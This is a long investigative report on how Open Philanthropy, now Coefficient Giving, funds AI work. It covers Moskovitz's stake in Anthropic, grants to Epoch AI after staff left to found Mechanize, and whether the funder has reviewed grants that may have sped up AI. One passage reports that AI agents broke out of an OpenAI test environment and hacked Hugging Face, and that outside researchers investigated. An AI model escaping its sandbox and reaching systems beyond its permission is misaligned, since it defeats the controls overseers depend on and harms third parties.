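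The transfer addresses the simplest accusation, that Moskovitz takes positions on AI to make himself richer. But the charitable money still grows or shrinks with Anthropic's value, so his giving isn't independent of the company. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1 trillion at the end of November, after a brief peak above $1.7 trillion. A stake worth $500 million in 2025 would probably be worth more than $1.3 billion by then if nobody had sold any of it. It is not publicly known whether the vehicle has sold shares or what it has done with any proceeds.

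Moskovitz also remained an observer on Anthropic's board, which normally means attending meetings without a vote. He told Stratechery that this was one reason to think he and his colleagues understood the industry and weren't naive about it. Open Philanthropy had once hoped to learn about the field in the same way from its seat at OpenAI. An observer can ask awkward questions and, as far as confidentiality allows, use what he learns in his giving. But Moskovitz has not said what he has changed at Anthropic, or how he keeps his role there separate from decisions about grants to groups that criticise it.

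In September 2026, Smith raised with Berger the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger answered that it definitely was not, and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The claim about personal stakes may well be true of Berger, who was at first a bit sceptical of the organisation's interest in AI, but it is harder to accept for the organisation as a whole, given where its co-founder works and what its main donor bought.

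The question will become more pressing if Anthropic's employees start giving through Coefficient Giving, as Smith and others expect. The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Karnofsky himself noted in 2026 that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims.

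METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. When Transformer asked Coefficient Giving about the coming wealth, Coefficient Giving talked about working with more donors and the more than $300 million it had raised from them for global health. It invites anyone who wants to give over $250,000 a year to join its funds, and a rule like METR's would force it to turn away some of the richest people likely to accept.

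## What did Open Philanthropy say when Epoch AI researchers left to found Mechanize?

Open Philanthropy apparently said nothing in public. The grant pages for Epoch on Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' websites do not mention Mechanize. A search of press coverage and forum discussions about the departures also found no comment from Open Philanthropy, its staff or Moskovitz, though it could have missed a social media post or podcast remark. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, answered critics. Open Philanthropy has continued to fund Epoch, giving it $26.1 million since the month of the departures, more than it had given in total until then.

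### What the funder paid for

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that measures AI development and tries to forecast it. Its staff study what limits the growth of AI models and build benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do. They also track data centres and estimate each site's computing power from land use maps, gas turbine permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

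Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI. The description of the 2023 grant adds the economic effects of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy filed these grants under potential risks from advanced AI, but did not write that Epoch would make AI safer or slow it down.

The funder's pages and Epoch AI's *Funders* together list nine grants, worth $47.8 million:

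| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 or February 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
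| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants make up about 96% of the donations whose size Epoch lists. Epoch also earns money from contracts, including some with AI companies, but the funder is by far its largest donor and was the one best placed to ask it questions.

The date of the $4.1 million grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025, two months before the departures. Epoch gives April 2024, as did its older list, *Our Funding*. One may be the date of the decision and the other the date of a later step, such as signing the agreement, but neither organisation explains the difference. The date affects how to judge the funder, because staff deciding in April 2024 would have had ten months' less evidence of what people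 at Epoch believed about AI risk.

The $8.5 million grant is dated April 2025, with no day given, so it may have come before or after the news about Mechanize. Staff had probably investigated a grant of that size before the news broke, so the grant is weak evidence of how they reacted.

### From Epoch to Google

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. They planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would make it possible to automate the whole economy, and they wanted to bring about the resulting abundance as soon as possible. They were therefore explicit about wanting to speed up AI.

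Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had left Epoch before the announcement, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected to stay about another month. Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished the founders well. Some readers took that as an endorsement, though most employers do the same when colleagues leave on good terms. The criticism soon spread to Epoch. According to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), one of Epoch's directors joked about getting a "comms crisis" as a birthday present.

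Mechanize started with software engineering. It puts an AI agent into a simulated working environment and gives it a realistic job, such as adding a feature, deploying an application or finding the fault in unfamiliar code. The system grades the result automatically, and developers can use the grades both to train and to test the model, as ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) explains. In May 2026 the company released GBA Eval, which gives an agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

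Epoch also builds hard tests for AI. The main difference is that Epoch publishes the results so that people can see what models can do, whereas Mechanize designs its environments so that models can practise in them and improve. But a developer can also treat a public benchmark as a target, and someone who has learned to write good tests at Epoch has a skill that is valuable for training models.

Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026, when it raised $9.1 million. According to ifeng, the investors included Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Karnofsky about the OpenAI grant, and Adam D'Angelo, who had been on OpenAI's board with Toner. In August, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company, which then had about 35 people. Google would get a non-exclusive license to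 the technology and hire some of the staff. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a report that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind since August.

Google wanted help because many people considered its coding agents worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). If the deal works, Google will catch up faster in one of the most commercially important uses of AI, and its two rivals will have more reason to hurry. The price reflects how much Google expected to gain, but it doesn't measure how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. Google had plenty of other ways to improve its coding models and might have got much of the same benefit by hiring other people.

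### What Sevilla said

Sevilla stayed at Epoch and replied to critics in a forum discussion within days of the announcement. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be transparent about this, but had often changed his mind and found it time-consuming to announce every update.

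He also separated his own opinions from Epoch's. He said that its employees held a range of views and that this helped them work out what would happen. He said that people who disagreed with his outlook could still use Epoch's research, and that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, both relied heavily on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, had given Epoch $200,000 for a new benchmark a few months earlier.

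Sevilla said on X that he personally supported faster AI development on balance, so that people could benefit sooner. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentration of power and people gradually losing influence over their own affairs. He said he "selfishly" cared about his friends and family, and that for some of his older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20.

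Sevilla said that, in a hypothetical choice, he would refuse to wait 100 years to reduce the chance that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk a hundredfold, but he didn't think anyone actually faced this choice. A funder that gives much weight to future generations would probably accept the delay even for the smaller reduction. So some of Sevilla's disagreement with people worried about AI risk is over how to weigh people alive now against people who may live later, which better data from Epoch wouldn't settle.

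Several readers objected that someone in Sevilla's position should not favour his own family. He answered that caring more about the people one loves is normal, and that he had turned down chances to join major AI laboratories because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. Turning them down counts in his favour. If he had left Epoch once his views changed, as some may think he should have, he might have joined one of those laboratories.

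His replies are candid, and he was the person best placed to speak for Epoch. But in them he mostly described what he believed, and did not discuss how much of the founders' paid time at Epoch had gone into ideas they later used at Mechanize, which is what a funder would most need to know.

### Did Epoch owe its funders anything?

Much of the anger came from people who had thought of Epoch as part of the AI safety movement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called Epoch an "AI Safety organization" in *You Better Mechanize* and described Mechanize as a pivot. Epoch had raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024. One reader thought that, without a disclaimer, these posts made it reasonable to assume Epoch roughly shared forum users' concerns.

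Other readers replied that Epoch had only ever tried to understand AI. The grant descriptions support them, since Open Philanthropy paid for research on trends and forecasts and received a good deal of both. The programme name "potential risks from advanced AI" explains why Open Philanthropy wanted the research, but doesn't show that Epoch promised to hold any particular view about those risks. Nobody in the discussion cited a commitment that Epoch or the three founders had broken.

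It is harder to say how much Open Philanthropy knew. One reader listened to three podcasts featuring people from Epoch and concluded that the Mechanize founders did not accept the usual arguments about AI risk at all. The reader thought the last hour or so of one podcast, a debate between Barnett and Erdil, came close to open mockery of those arguments. Another reader said that Barnett in particular had been very open about his dissenting views, and a third found a January 2025 post in which Sevilla called slowing down AI development a mistake.

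If Open Philanthropy decided on the $4.1 million grant in February 2025, that post was already public. If it decided in April 2024, staff would have had only earlier signs, such as what Barnett had written. Either way, AI grantmaking specialists who read Epoch's work closely probably had some idea that its researchers disagreed with them. They may have known what they were funding and thought it worthwhile, which would be a good defence, but Open Philanthropy hasn't said so publicly.

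One reader argued that if the funders were worried about the employees' views, it was partly up to them to ask for more information or some kind of guarantee, though the reader added that this might have happened in private. Another thought funders should assess the whole organisation as well as the proposal. Both suggestions are sensible, but testing researchers for the right opinions would make Epoch less useful, because governments and companies would have less reason to trust forecasts from a group that could employ only people who already feared AI. Funders would do much less harm by asking who owns the benchmarks, or what happens if staff want to build a company on them.

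A much smaller donor did discuss acceleration in public. Explaining a token grant to Epoch on Manifund, a site where donors publish their reasons for funding projects, the donor worried that good information about AI might persuade more people to join the race, or increase the pressure on companies that learned they were behind. The donor guessed that neither effect was large, because many people already recognised that AI was important, and the leading laboratories already understood the situation better than most and so had less to learn from Epoch. Open Philanthropy's short grant descriptions contain no similar argument, though this one takes only a few sentences. The donor considered only what readers might do with Epoch's research, and didn't mention that the researchers might leave and use their expertise to build more capable AI.

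Another reader asked whether Epoch should have returned money it raised before its views changed. In February 2023, Epoch was seeking enough money to last until September 2025, so it may well have spent donations after its outlook had changed. The reader suggested asking whether a donor would still have paid for such a long period if it had known Epoch's views would change. If not, Epoch might have an ethical duty to return the unspent money or pass it on to another group. The reader compared this to an imagined progressive campaign group that became moderate and kept spending progressives' donations.

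The reader admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Epoch's shift was smaller, and its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Somebody else asked where a duty to refund donors would end, and whether the careers charity 80,000 Hours should also give refunds after deciding to concentrate on AI. A change in an organisation's mission seems a better reason for a refund than a change in its director's opinions. Donors would have had a strong complaint if Epoch had used general support to build training environments for AI companies. Their complaint is weaker because three people left to do that with investors' money, and it would be odd to make Epoch pay for its former employees' decision.

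Open Philanthropy does not seem to have said whether it felt misled, but the later grants are hard to reconcile with a strong sense of betrayal.

### The claim that the money "basically" went to Mechanize

The accusation came up again in a 2026 forum exchange, when a commenter wrote that the Mechanize founders had defended themselves badly for "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". Another reader asked for a source and an explanation of what "basically" meant.

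The commenter answered that Besiroglu and Erdil had worked at Epoch, which Open Philanthropy mostly funded. The commenter also remembered a post on X saying that the two had worked on something very similar to Mechanize while at Epoch, but couldn't find it, and accepted that saying they had definitely built the company there would be too strong. The other reader replied that the original wording was very misleading because it suggested that Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund Mechanize. The commenter agreed that this suggestion was incorrect. The edited comment kept the disputed phrase but added that the founders had done related research at Epoch, which Open Philanthropy funded.

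The commenter still thought it very likely that some of the grant money had supported early work on the start-up through the founders' salaries. This is plausible, since the founders had published an argument while at Epoch that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, and Barnett described Mechanize as a bet on that view. If Besiroglu and Erdil stayed for a month after the launch, they must also have been planning the company while Epoch was still paying them. But people often have business ideas in their jobs, and publishing research on automation is very different from building the software to automate things.

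The sums involved were probably small. If Besiroglu and Erdil each earned $200,000 a year (an invented figure), their last month at Epoch would have cost about $33,000, even if they had spent all of it working on Mechanize. Their reputations and what they had learned over several years were worth far more to Mechanize. SiliconANGLE introduced Besiroglu as notable for co-founding Epoch. As with the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's money may have mattered less than the standing it helped people acquire.

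The exchange also covered whether Mechanize had used Epoch's work. In April 2025 a critic had wondered if the company would have to pay Epoch for its benchmarks, and the 2026 commenter linked to a post on X that seemed to imply that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. If so, some donor-funded research went to the company, though Epoch got something in return. A description of what Epoch sold, if anything, and for how much would help resolve this.

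Finally, the commenter held Open Philanthropy "a little on the hook" for funding benchmarks in areas where AI was still weak, because laboratories then train their models to do better on them. This complaint would apply even if nobody had left Epoch. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 for FrontierMath funded a small part of this benchmark work. According to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, it paid for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on some of the problems, and for checks that the test captured what models could do.

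### The grants after April 2025

The first grant that clearly came after the departures was $2.7 million in March 2026 for a specific project, the public data centre tracker. The tracker is easy to defend on safety grounds because governments can't oversee computing power they don't know about. In July, Coefficient Giving added $600,000 for computing costs.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded Epoch $22.7 million in general support, which counts against reading those two grants as a sign of caution. The award was more than Open Philanthropy had given Epoch in total through April 2025, and Epoch can spend it as it sees fit. It came about a month after reports that Google had completed its deal with Mechanize, so Coefficient Giving very likely knew by then how the departures had turned out.

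Epoch AI gives a purpose for each of these grants but mentions no conditions about departing staff, ownership of benchmarks or work that could speed up AI, though the grant agreements may contain some. On the same page, Epoch says that it is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and that many of its projects may help advance the technology. It says it chooses these projects because their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters most.

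With all this in public view, it would be hard for Coefficient Giving to argue in future that Epoch had misled it. The size of the October grant suggests that it considers good public information about AI worth some risk of acceleration. There is a strong case for that view, because the funder's own letters and policy work depend on knowing how fast AI is moving, and few other groups publish such data. But readers have to infer the funder's reasoning from the grant's date and size, because Coefficient Giving does not seem to have explained whether or how Mechanize affected its decision.

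## Has Open Philanthropy changed its practice because of these cases?

Open Philanthropy has changed how it works many times since 2017, but it has rarely linked a change to any of the three disputed matters. In the clearest case, Karnofsky wanted to clarify his part in funding decisions when he left in 2024, especially because he was married to the president of an AI company. Open Philanthropy's published explanations for new grantmaking rules do not mention the OpenAI grant or Mechanize.

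The funder explained most of the changes as it made them, in its annual posts, in Davis's 2018 post on grant check-ins, and in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (about September 2026).

| Date | Change | Reason given at the time | Does the reason refer to a disputed matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Light check-ins replace in-depth, published reviews of each grant | Single results teach little when most grants are long shots | No |
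| April 2019 | A small team starts to assess the impact of past grants | Staff's reviews of their own grants need some independent assessment | No |
| April 2021 | That team's work stops for the time being | Staff changes and the search for new causes | No |
| After November 2022 | A higher bar for grants against global catastrophic risks, including AI | Avoiding the rash spending of the period when FTX money was plentiful | No |
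| March 2024 | Berger wants a higher bar for grants that could look profligate or irresponsible | Reputational harm from one grant, for Wytham Abbey | No |
| April 2024 | Karnofsky leaves | Confusion about his role in grants, and his marriage | Yes, the ties to AI companies |
| March 2025 | A new team and a call for proposals expand technical AI safety grants | Earlier spending was too slow | No |
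| 2025 | Quicker approval for grants under that call | Letting the team move faster | No |
| By September 2026 | Shorter investigations and fewer approvals | Powerful AI may arrive soon | No |
| October 2026 | Giving away shares received from AI and biosecurity investments | Keeping its AI policy work independent | Only in general terms |

A stated reason can be incomplete, and staff may have talked about OpenAI when they made some of these decisions. But relying on stated reasons is better than guessing from the dates. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) said he wanted to be more careful about grants that might look irresponsible, referring to Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. He wrote this four months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the timing alone could wrongly suggest that he was responding to the dismissal.

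### Grants to AI companies

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have made another general-support grant to a company building frontier AI. Its annual posts mention none after OpenAI. Of the 25 AI grants on one page of its database in November 2025, none went to a frontier company, and the largest was $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford.

The absence of another grant like the one to OpenAI is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy learned anything from that case. It may not have had another occasion to make one, because OpenAI and later Anthropic could raise money from investors and had little use for a grant. Open Philanthropy also doesn't seem to have published a rule against such grants.

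Its way of influencing the companies has changed more visibly. In 2017 it hoped to improve OpenAI's decisions through a board seat. By 2026 it was paying for outside scrutiny, and Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". When AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two colleagues from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood that grant in November 2025. At $36.6 million, it was larger than the whole OpenAI grant.

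A critic of the 2017 partnership might well have recommended this approach, because an outside group can publish what it finds, while a director owes the company confidentiality. But Berger explained it by saying that governments move slowly and struggle to keep expert staff. He didn't mention Karnofsky's or Toner's experience on OpenAI's board.

### What it publishes about grants

Open Philanthropy's 2017 page on OpenAI included a long argument, personal disclosures and questions for follow-up. Its later pages on Epoch AI have only a few sentences each. The OpenAI grant did not cause this change. In September 2016, Open Philanthropy gave up the goal of explaining every decision, so the long page on OpenAI was already an exception.

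Other changes have affected what outsiders can see. In March 2018, Karnofsky reported that staff now checked all public content for communications problems before publishing it. Seven years later, Berger said Open Philanthropy might drop its grants database. He said the database nearly duplicated the one kept by Good Ventures and generally left out other donors' grants because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit for them.

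Those other donors now matter more. They supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion the organisation directed in 2025, according to Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving. If the databases still leave out most of that money, up to a fifth of the year's giving may not appear in them, and that share will grow if the funder attracts the AI wealth it expects. Some donors may publish their own lists, but a reader trying to trace money to a particular AI group would have to know where to find them.

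Longer explanations may be getting easier to produce. Berger also wrote in his letter that staff were sharing tools built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for grant write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations. He presented the tools as a way to give more while keeping the staff small, and did not say whether the public would see more of the reasoning.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

The current conflict-of-interest policy acknowledges close ties between staff and grantees, but the annual posts do not report any change to it in response to Amodei, Karnofsky or Anthropic. The October 2026 decision to give away shares comes closest to such a change, but it covers only what the organisation itself might gain from AI companies, not what its staff, their families or its donors might gain.

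Individuals still disclose some ties voluntarily. In his 2026 letter, Berger praised the growth of MATS, a training programme, and disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined it as a research manager in December. The disclosure was clear and well placed, but he did not say who would now decide on grants to MATS.

### Who measures past grants

In 2017, Karnofsky expected a serious review of past grants to be more useful a year or two later. By April 2019, he had made this review a major priority, with Davis in charge. He hoped to have a much better idea by 2020 of what one or two groups of grants had achieved.

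The work that followed was of limited use for finding harm. Karnofsky reported in May 2020 that the team was studying cases in which the funding had "plausibly led to significant impact". This is a sensible way to start learning what success looks like, but it leaves out grants that did damage. Suppose a funder makes ten grants, of which one does 1,000 units of good, one does 400 units of harm and eight do nothing. Someone who reviewed only the apparent success would put the net good at 1,000 units, when it is actually 600.

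The team also had the most success where results come quickly. Karnofsky wrote that the picture was becoming clearer for criminal justice and farm animal welfare, but that there was still no reliable process that staff could repeat elsewhere. A year later he announced the pause and said the work would continue later. The annual posts since then don't report that the team has started again.

Open Philanthropy has supported evaluation in other fields. Good Ventures' *Center for Global Development* describes a $100,000 grant, awarded in October 2019, to study what that think tank had achieved. The study was to cover policy ideas that had not yet produced results as well as past victories, a better design than studying successes alone. According to a newsletter from Open Philanthropy (2025), besides the outside check of its housing analysis, the funder commissioned a case study of how farm animal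 campaigns had developed and what they had achieved, and published the findings.

The portfolio review that staff completed in 2017 is still the only retrospective on AI grants mentioned in the annual posts, and Open Philanthropy said only that it might publish a summary. More recent research posts are about future plans. Claire Zabel, a long-serving grantmaker, leads a team that is working out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Berger's letter also listed rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026, because someone has to turn outside papers on AI strategy into funding plans.

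AI grants are harder to judge than grants with countable results, such as those for hen welfare, because nobody can observe a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. Davis had also warned in 2018 that grants for policy and for building up a field seldom clearly succeed or fail. But Open Philanthropy could have answered some questions about the OpenAI partnership without measuring its effect on the world, such as whether it had led to any specific decision.

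### The mistakes it has named

The annual posts from 2019 to 2023 do not identify any mistakes in the AI grants. The closest is a remark in the May 2020 post that research on questions such as how soon transformative AI might arrive had proved "significantly more challenging than expected". The team had started on several questions and narrowed them to one. In 2022, Karnofsky and Berger acknowledged that they had never had a clear theory of how to win political support for much higher immigration, but they wrote nothing comparable about AI. Berger's May 2023 post has no such passage either.

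The posts became more self-critical in March 2024, when Berger included a section on lessons learned. One lesson directly concerned AI. Grants to reduce global catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff responsible for them only doubled, so Open Philanthropy had too few people to act on all the opportunities that appeared when AI became prominent. Berger thought he should have hired faster. He also admitted that Open Philanthropy had been wrong to expect FTX's charitable fund, which collapsed with the exchange, to give tens of billions of dollars to work on AI and other catastrophic risks.

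Berger's March 2025 post contained the fullest admission about AI. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to spend on technical safety research, which received roughly $50 million in 2024, because it had struggled to hire senior experts and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. It had then been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. He added that it had probably also been too slow to hire staff for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft.

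Berger raised one possible harm in the same post, a political one. He wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and so contributed to the backlash against AI regulation. He noted that the first version of a California safety bill seemed to have stirred up some thoughtful and influential opponents. He was asking about advocates in general and did not name a grant.

By March 2026, Berger was again describing a "slow start" on technical safety. He also said that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. In its admissions about AI, the funder says it hired too late, spent too little or underestimated how fast AI would improve. It has not listed an AI grant that made things worse.

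Open Philanthropy did act on those admissions. In the year after Berger called the spending too slow, technical safety grants more than tripled, and staff changed the approval process to help achieve this. Berger had explained the causes of the slow spending and said what he would do about it, and a year later he reported the result. Few funders do this so clearly, and it shows that a public review can change practice at this organisation.

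But while a funder that has been too slow should hire, delegate and approve grants sooner, one that has made a harmful grant may need more investigation and somebody with the authority to object, both of which take time. If the published lessons are nearly all about slowness, the organisation will keep trying to move faster. That may still be right, because few other donors were funding AI safety and delay had real downsides. But readers can't tell whether the organisation weighed those downsides against the risk of acceleration, or never reviewed a case that would have shown that risk.

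### A castle and a laboratory

Open Philanthropy showed with Wytham Abbey that it can discuss a harmful grant in public. It helped pay for the building as a venue for conferences and retreats. In his 2024 post, Berger explained that the proposal came when FTX was promising large sums, which made money seem plentiful and lowered the standard for such grants. After FTX collapsed, the venue no longer met the standard, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell it.

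He did not regard that alone as a serious error. He argued that if a funder's expected resources fall by half, some of its past grants should now look too generous, and if none do, it was being too cautious before. A grant can therefore look too generous in hindsight and still have been reasonable when it was made. He thought his own mistake was failing to object at the time. He had seen little risk to Open Philanthropy and had not foreseen that a building people could mock as a "castle" would damage others who had no part in the purchase.

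In six short paragraphs, the explanation covers what the funder expected, what changed, what was bad luck and what was bad judgement, and what Berger would do differently. An account of the OpenAI grant would be harder to write because of boardroom confidentiality, and because the possible harm is much harder to measure than embarrassment. Still, Open Philanthropy could say what it thought in 2017 about acceleration, or whether it would now pay for a board seat, without revealing anything a director had heard.

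The comparison also makes the choice of lessons look awkward. In the same post, Berger discussed ChatGPT, the sudden public interest in AI, and press suspicion of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. He welcomed hard questions about the incentives of everyone in the policy debate, including Open Philanthropy. But he did not mention that it had funded OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's board had been in the news around the world only four months earlier.

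### The published lessons

Public self-correction has been part of Open Philanthropy's identity from the start. Good Ventures says on its website that it hopes philanthropists will increasingly share their "research, reasoning, results, and mistakes". The best-known example of self-correction is *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), published six months before the OpenAI grant, which explained how Karnofsky had come to see AI risk as a priority.

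Karnofsky first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007 and assumed that experts had good reasons for not worrying about it. As he got to know researchers, he concluded that no established field was responsible for the question. He had also become more impressed by the effective altruism movement, which had taken AI risk seriously early on.

His third change of mind matters most for the later dispute. He had once been very doubtful of projects that offered little chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust. After reading about the history of philanthropy, he grew more hopeful that donors could do great good through careful reasoning even where feedback was poor. He still thought such projects needed extra care, and he said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind on any of the three issues.

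The essay is honest and specific, and it helps explain why Open Philanthropy was willing to make a bet like the OpenAI grant. But Karnofsky was correcting his beliefs, not reporting damage done by a grant, and he described his old error as too much scepticism about a cause he now wanted to fund. The OpenAI grant later tested the third belief, because the grant depended heavily on reasoning about a distant future. He has not published a sequel that revisits that belief.

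The essay became one of 28 entries in a collection called "Notable Lessons". Open Philanthropy said the collection covered particularly important lessons it had learned or judgement calls it was making. Most of the entries are about judgement calls, and explain how it chooses causes, why it accepts high risks, what it admires in the history of philanthropy and how it investigates grants. One entry sets out the case for working on AI risk, including some reservations.

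The entry closest to an audit gives statistics on the accuracy of forecasts that staff made when recommending grants, and discusses the limits of the data. This is valuable because staff wrote the forecasts down before they knew the results. But it could still miss acceleration entirely, because staff may not have been asked to forecast it. No entry in the contents that Open Philanthropy published in 2025 was about OpenAI or the risk of speeding up AI.

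### More money, sooner

The funder's current strategy is to support both work to gain AI's benefits and work to reduce its risks. Berger and Emily Oehlsen explained why in two posts published in November 2025 and announced in the newsletter. Oehlsen is the organisation's president and has overseen its AI grants since March 2025. Berger and a colleague added a third post asking other donors to support AI safety.

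Pursuing both aims is reasonable if the funder can separate useful applications, such as designing medicines, from the general capabilities it fears. Open Philanthropy came closest to stating a limit in an older programme, innovation policy. Berger said in 2024 that the programme aimed to speed up growth and innovation "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technology". He did not explain how staff would decide what was undue, and the limit applied to grants for science and economic growth. The AI safety programme may have seemed not to need such a limit because safety was its purpose.

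Coefficient Giving's AI grants have since grown fast. In March 2026, Berger thought they might not rise dramatically that year because staff would be busy helping to create new organisations. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

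It gave two main reasons. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. As evidence, the funder cited AI agents that write software and the revenue growth of the leading companies. The second is that it expects a wave of new donors. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so it wants them to be ready to use that money well.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations so that it can spend more with a limited staff. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

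Coefficient Giving did not announce any check on acceleration with these changes. It said it would keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and would put results ahead of moving money, but both commitments are limits on waste. In his March letter, Berger had linked shorter investigations to "lower-risk grants", which implies that someone sorts grants by risk first, but he did not say whether the risk of improving AI's capabilities counts. Under the general guidance on hits-based giving, staff are still supposed to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, so an investigator who thought of acceleration would have grounds to raise it.

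Such a check could also appear in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals. The annual posts describe calls for research on technical safety, on governance and on benchmarks for AI agents, but don't say how applicants should handle results that might also improve AI. The calls themselves may cover this. It matters in practice for benchmarks, on which the technical safety team spent about $25 million in 2024, because companies can use them, as they can Epoch's, to decide what to improve next. OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of them to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

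Fewer approvals needn't mean worse judgement. The people closest to a grant may understand its side effects better than a senior manager would, and a slow process can also approve harmful grants, as critics say happened with OpenAI. But when fewer people see a proposal, it matters more that each of them thinks, unprompted, about whether the grant could speed up AI. Asking investigators to write a few sentences on whether and how it could do so would take very little of the time that Coefficient Giving is trying to save.

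Some of the new spending could work against acceleration. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is looking for people to found ambitious safety organisations, and it thinks many of the best candidates now work at frontier AI companies. If they leave, talent will flow out of those companies, whereas critics complain about talent flowing in. Coefficient Giving's stated reason was that such people could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it did not say that it hoped to slow the companies down.

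In his September 2026 interview with Smith, Berger said that the world was now seeing what his colleagues had predicted many years ago. That is a fair claim about their forecasts, and it strengthens the case for the safety grants. It doesn't support the OpenAI grant in the same way, because the sooner dangerous AI arrives, the more it matters whether Open Philanthropy's money brought it closer. Neither Berger nor Smith raised that issue.

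Epoch AI's latest renewal is the first known use of the faster process for a grant connected to one of the disputed cases. Coefficient Giving announced $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Epoch lists $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total, so this is probably the first year's share. Epoch will use the money to roughly triple its capacity, expand its benchmarks and data, and study the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving explained the decision by calling Epoch a public source of truth about where AI is heading. It did not mention Mechanize, or what would happen if more of Epoch's staff left to build the technology they had been measuring.

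## Who could require a fuller review, and what would it involve?

Moskovitz, Tuna and the board of Coefficient Giving could order a fuller review. Critics can only ask for one, because they cannot compel the organisation to open its files or its former leaders to answer questions.

### Fowler's case against the decision-makers

Stephen Fowler made the bluntest request on LessWrong in May 2024, the month in which OpenAI's exit agreements became public. He argued from three premises:

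- It was becoming clear that OpenAI was not giving safety proper priority over capabilities.
- This was the outcome to expect, because companies and individuals seldom turn down huge profits and power.
- People who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing at stake when they make them.

He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the OpenAI grant should have any part in AI safety decisions again. He added that objective third parties might need to re-examine every major decision those people had helped make, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano. He also said he knew nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

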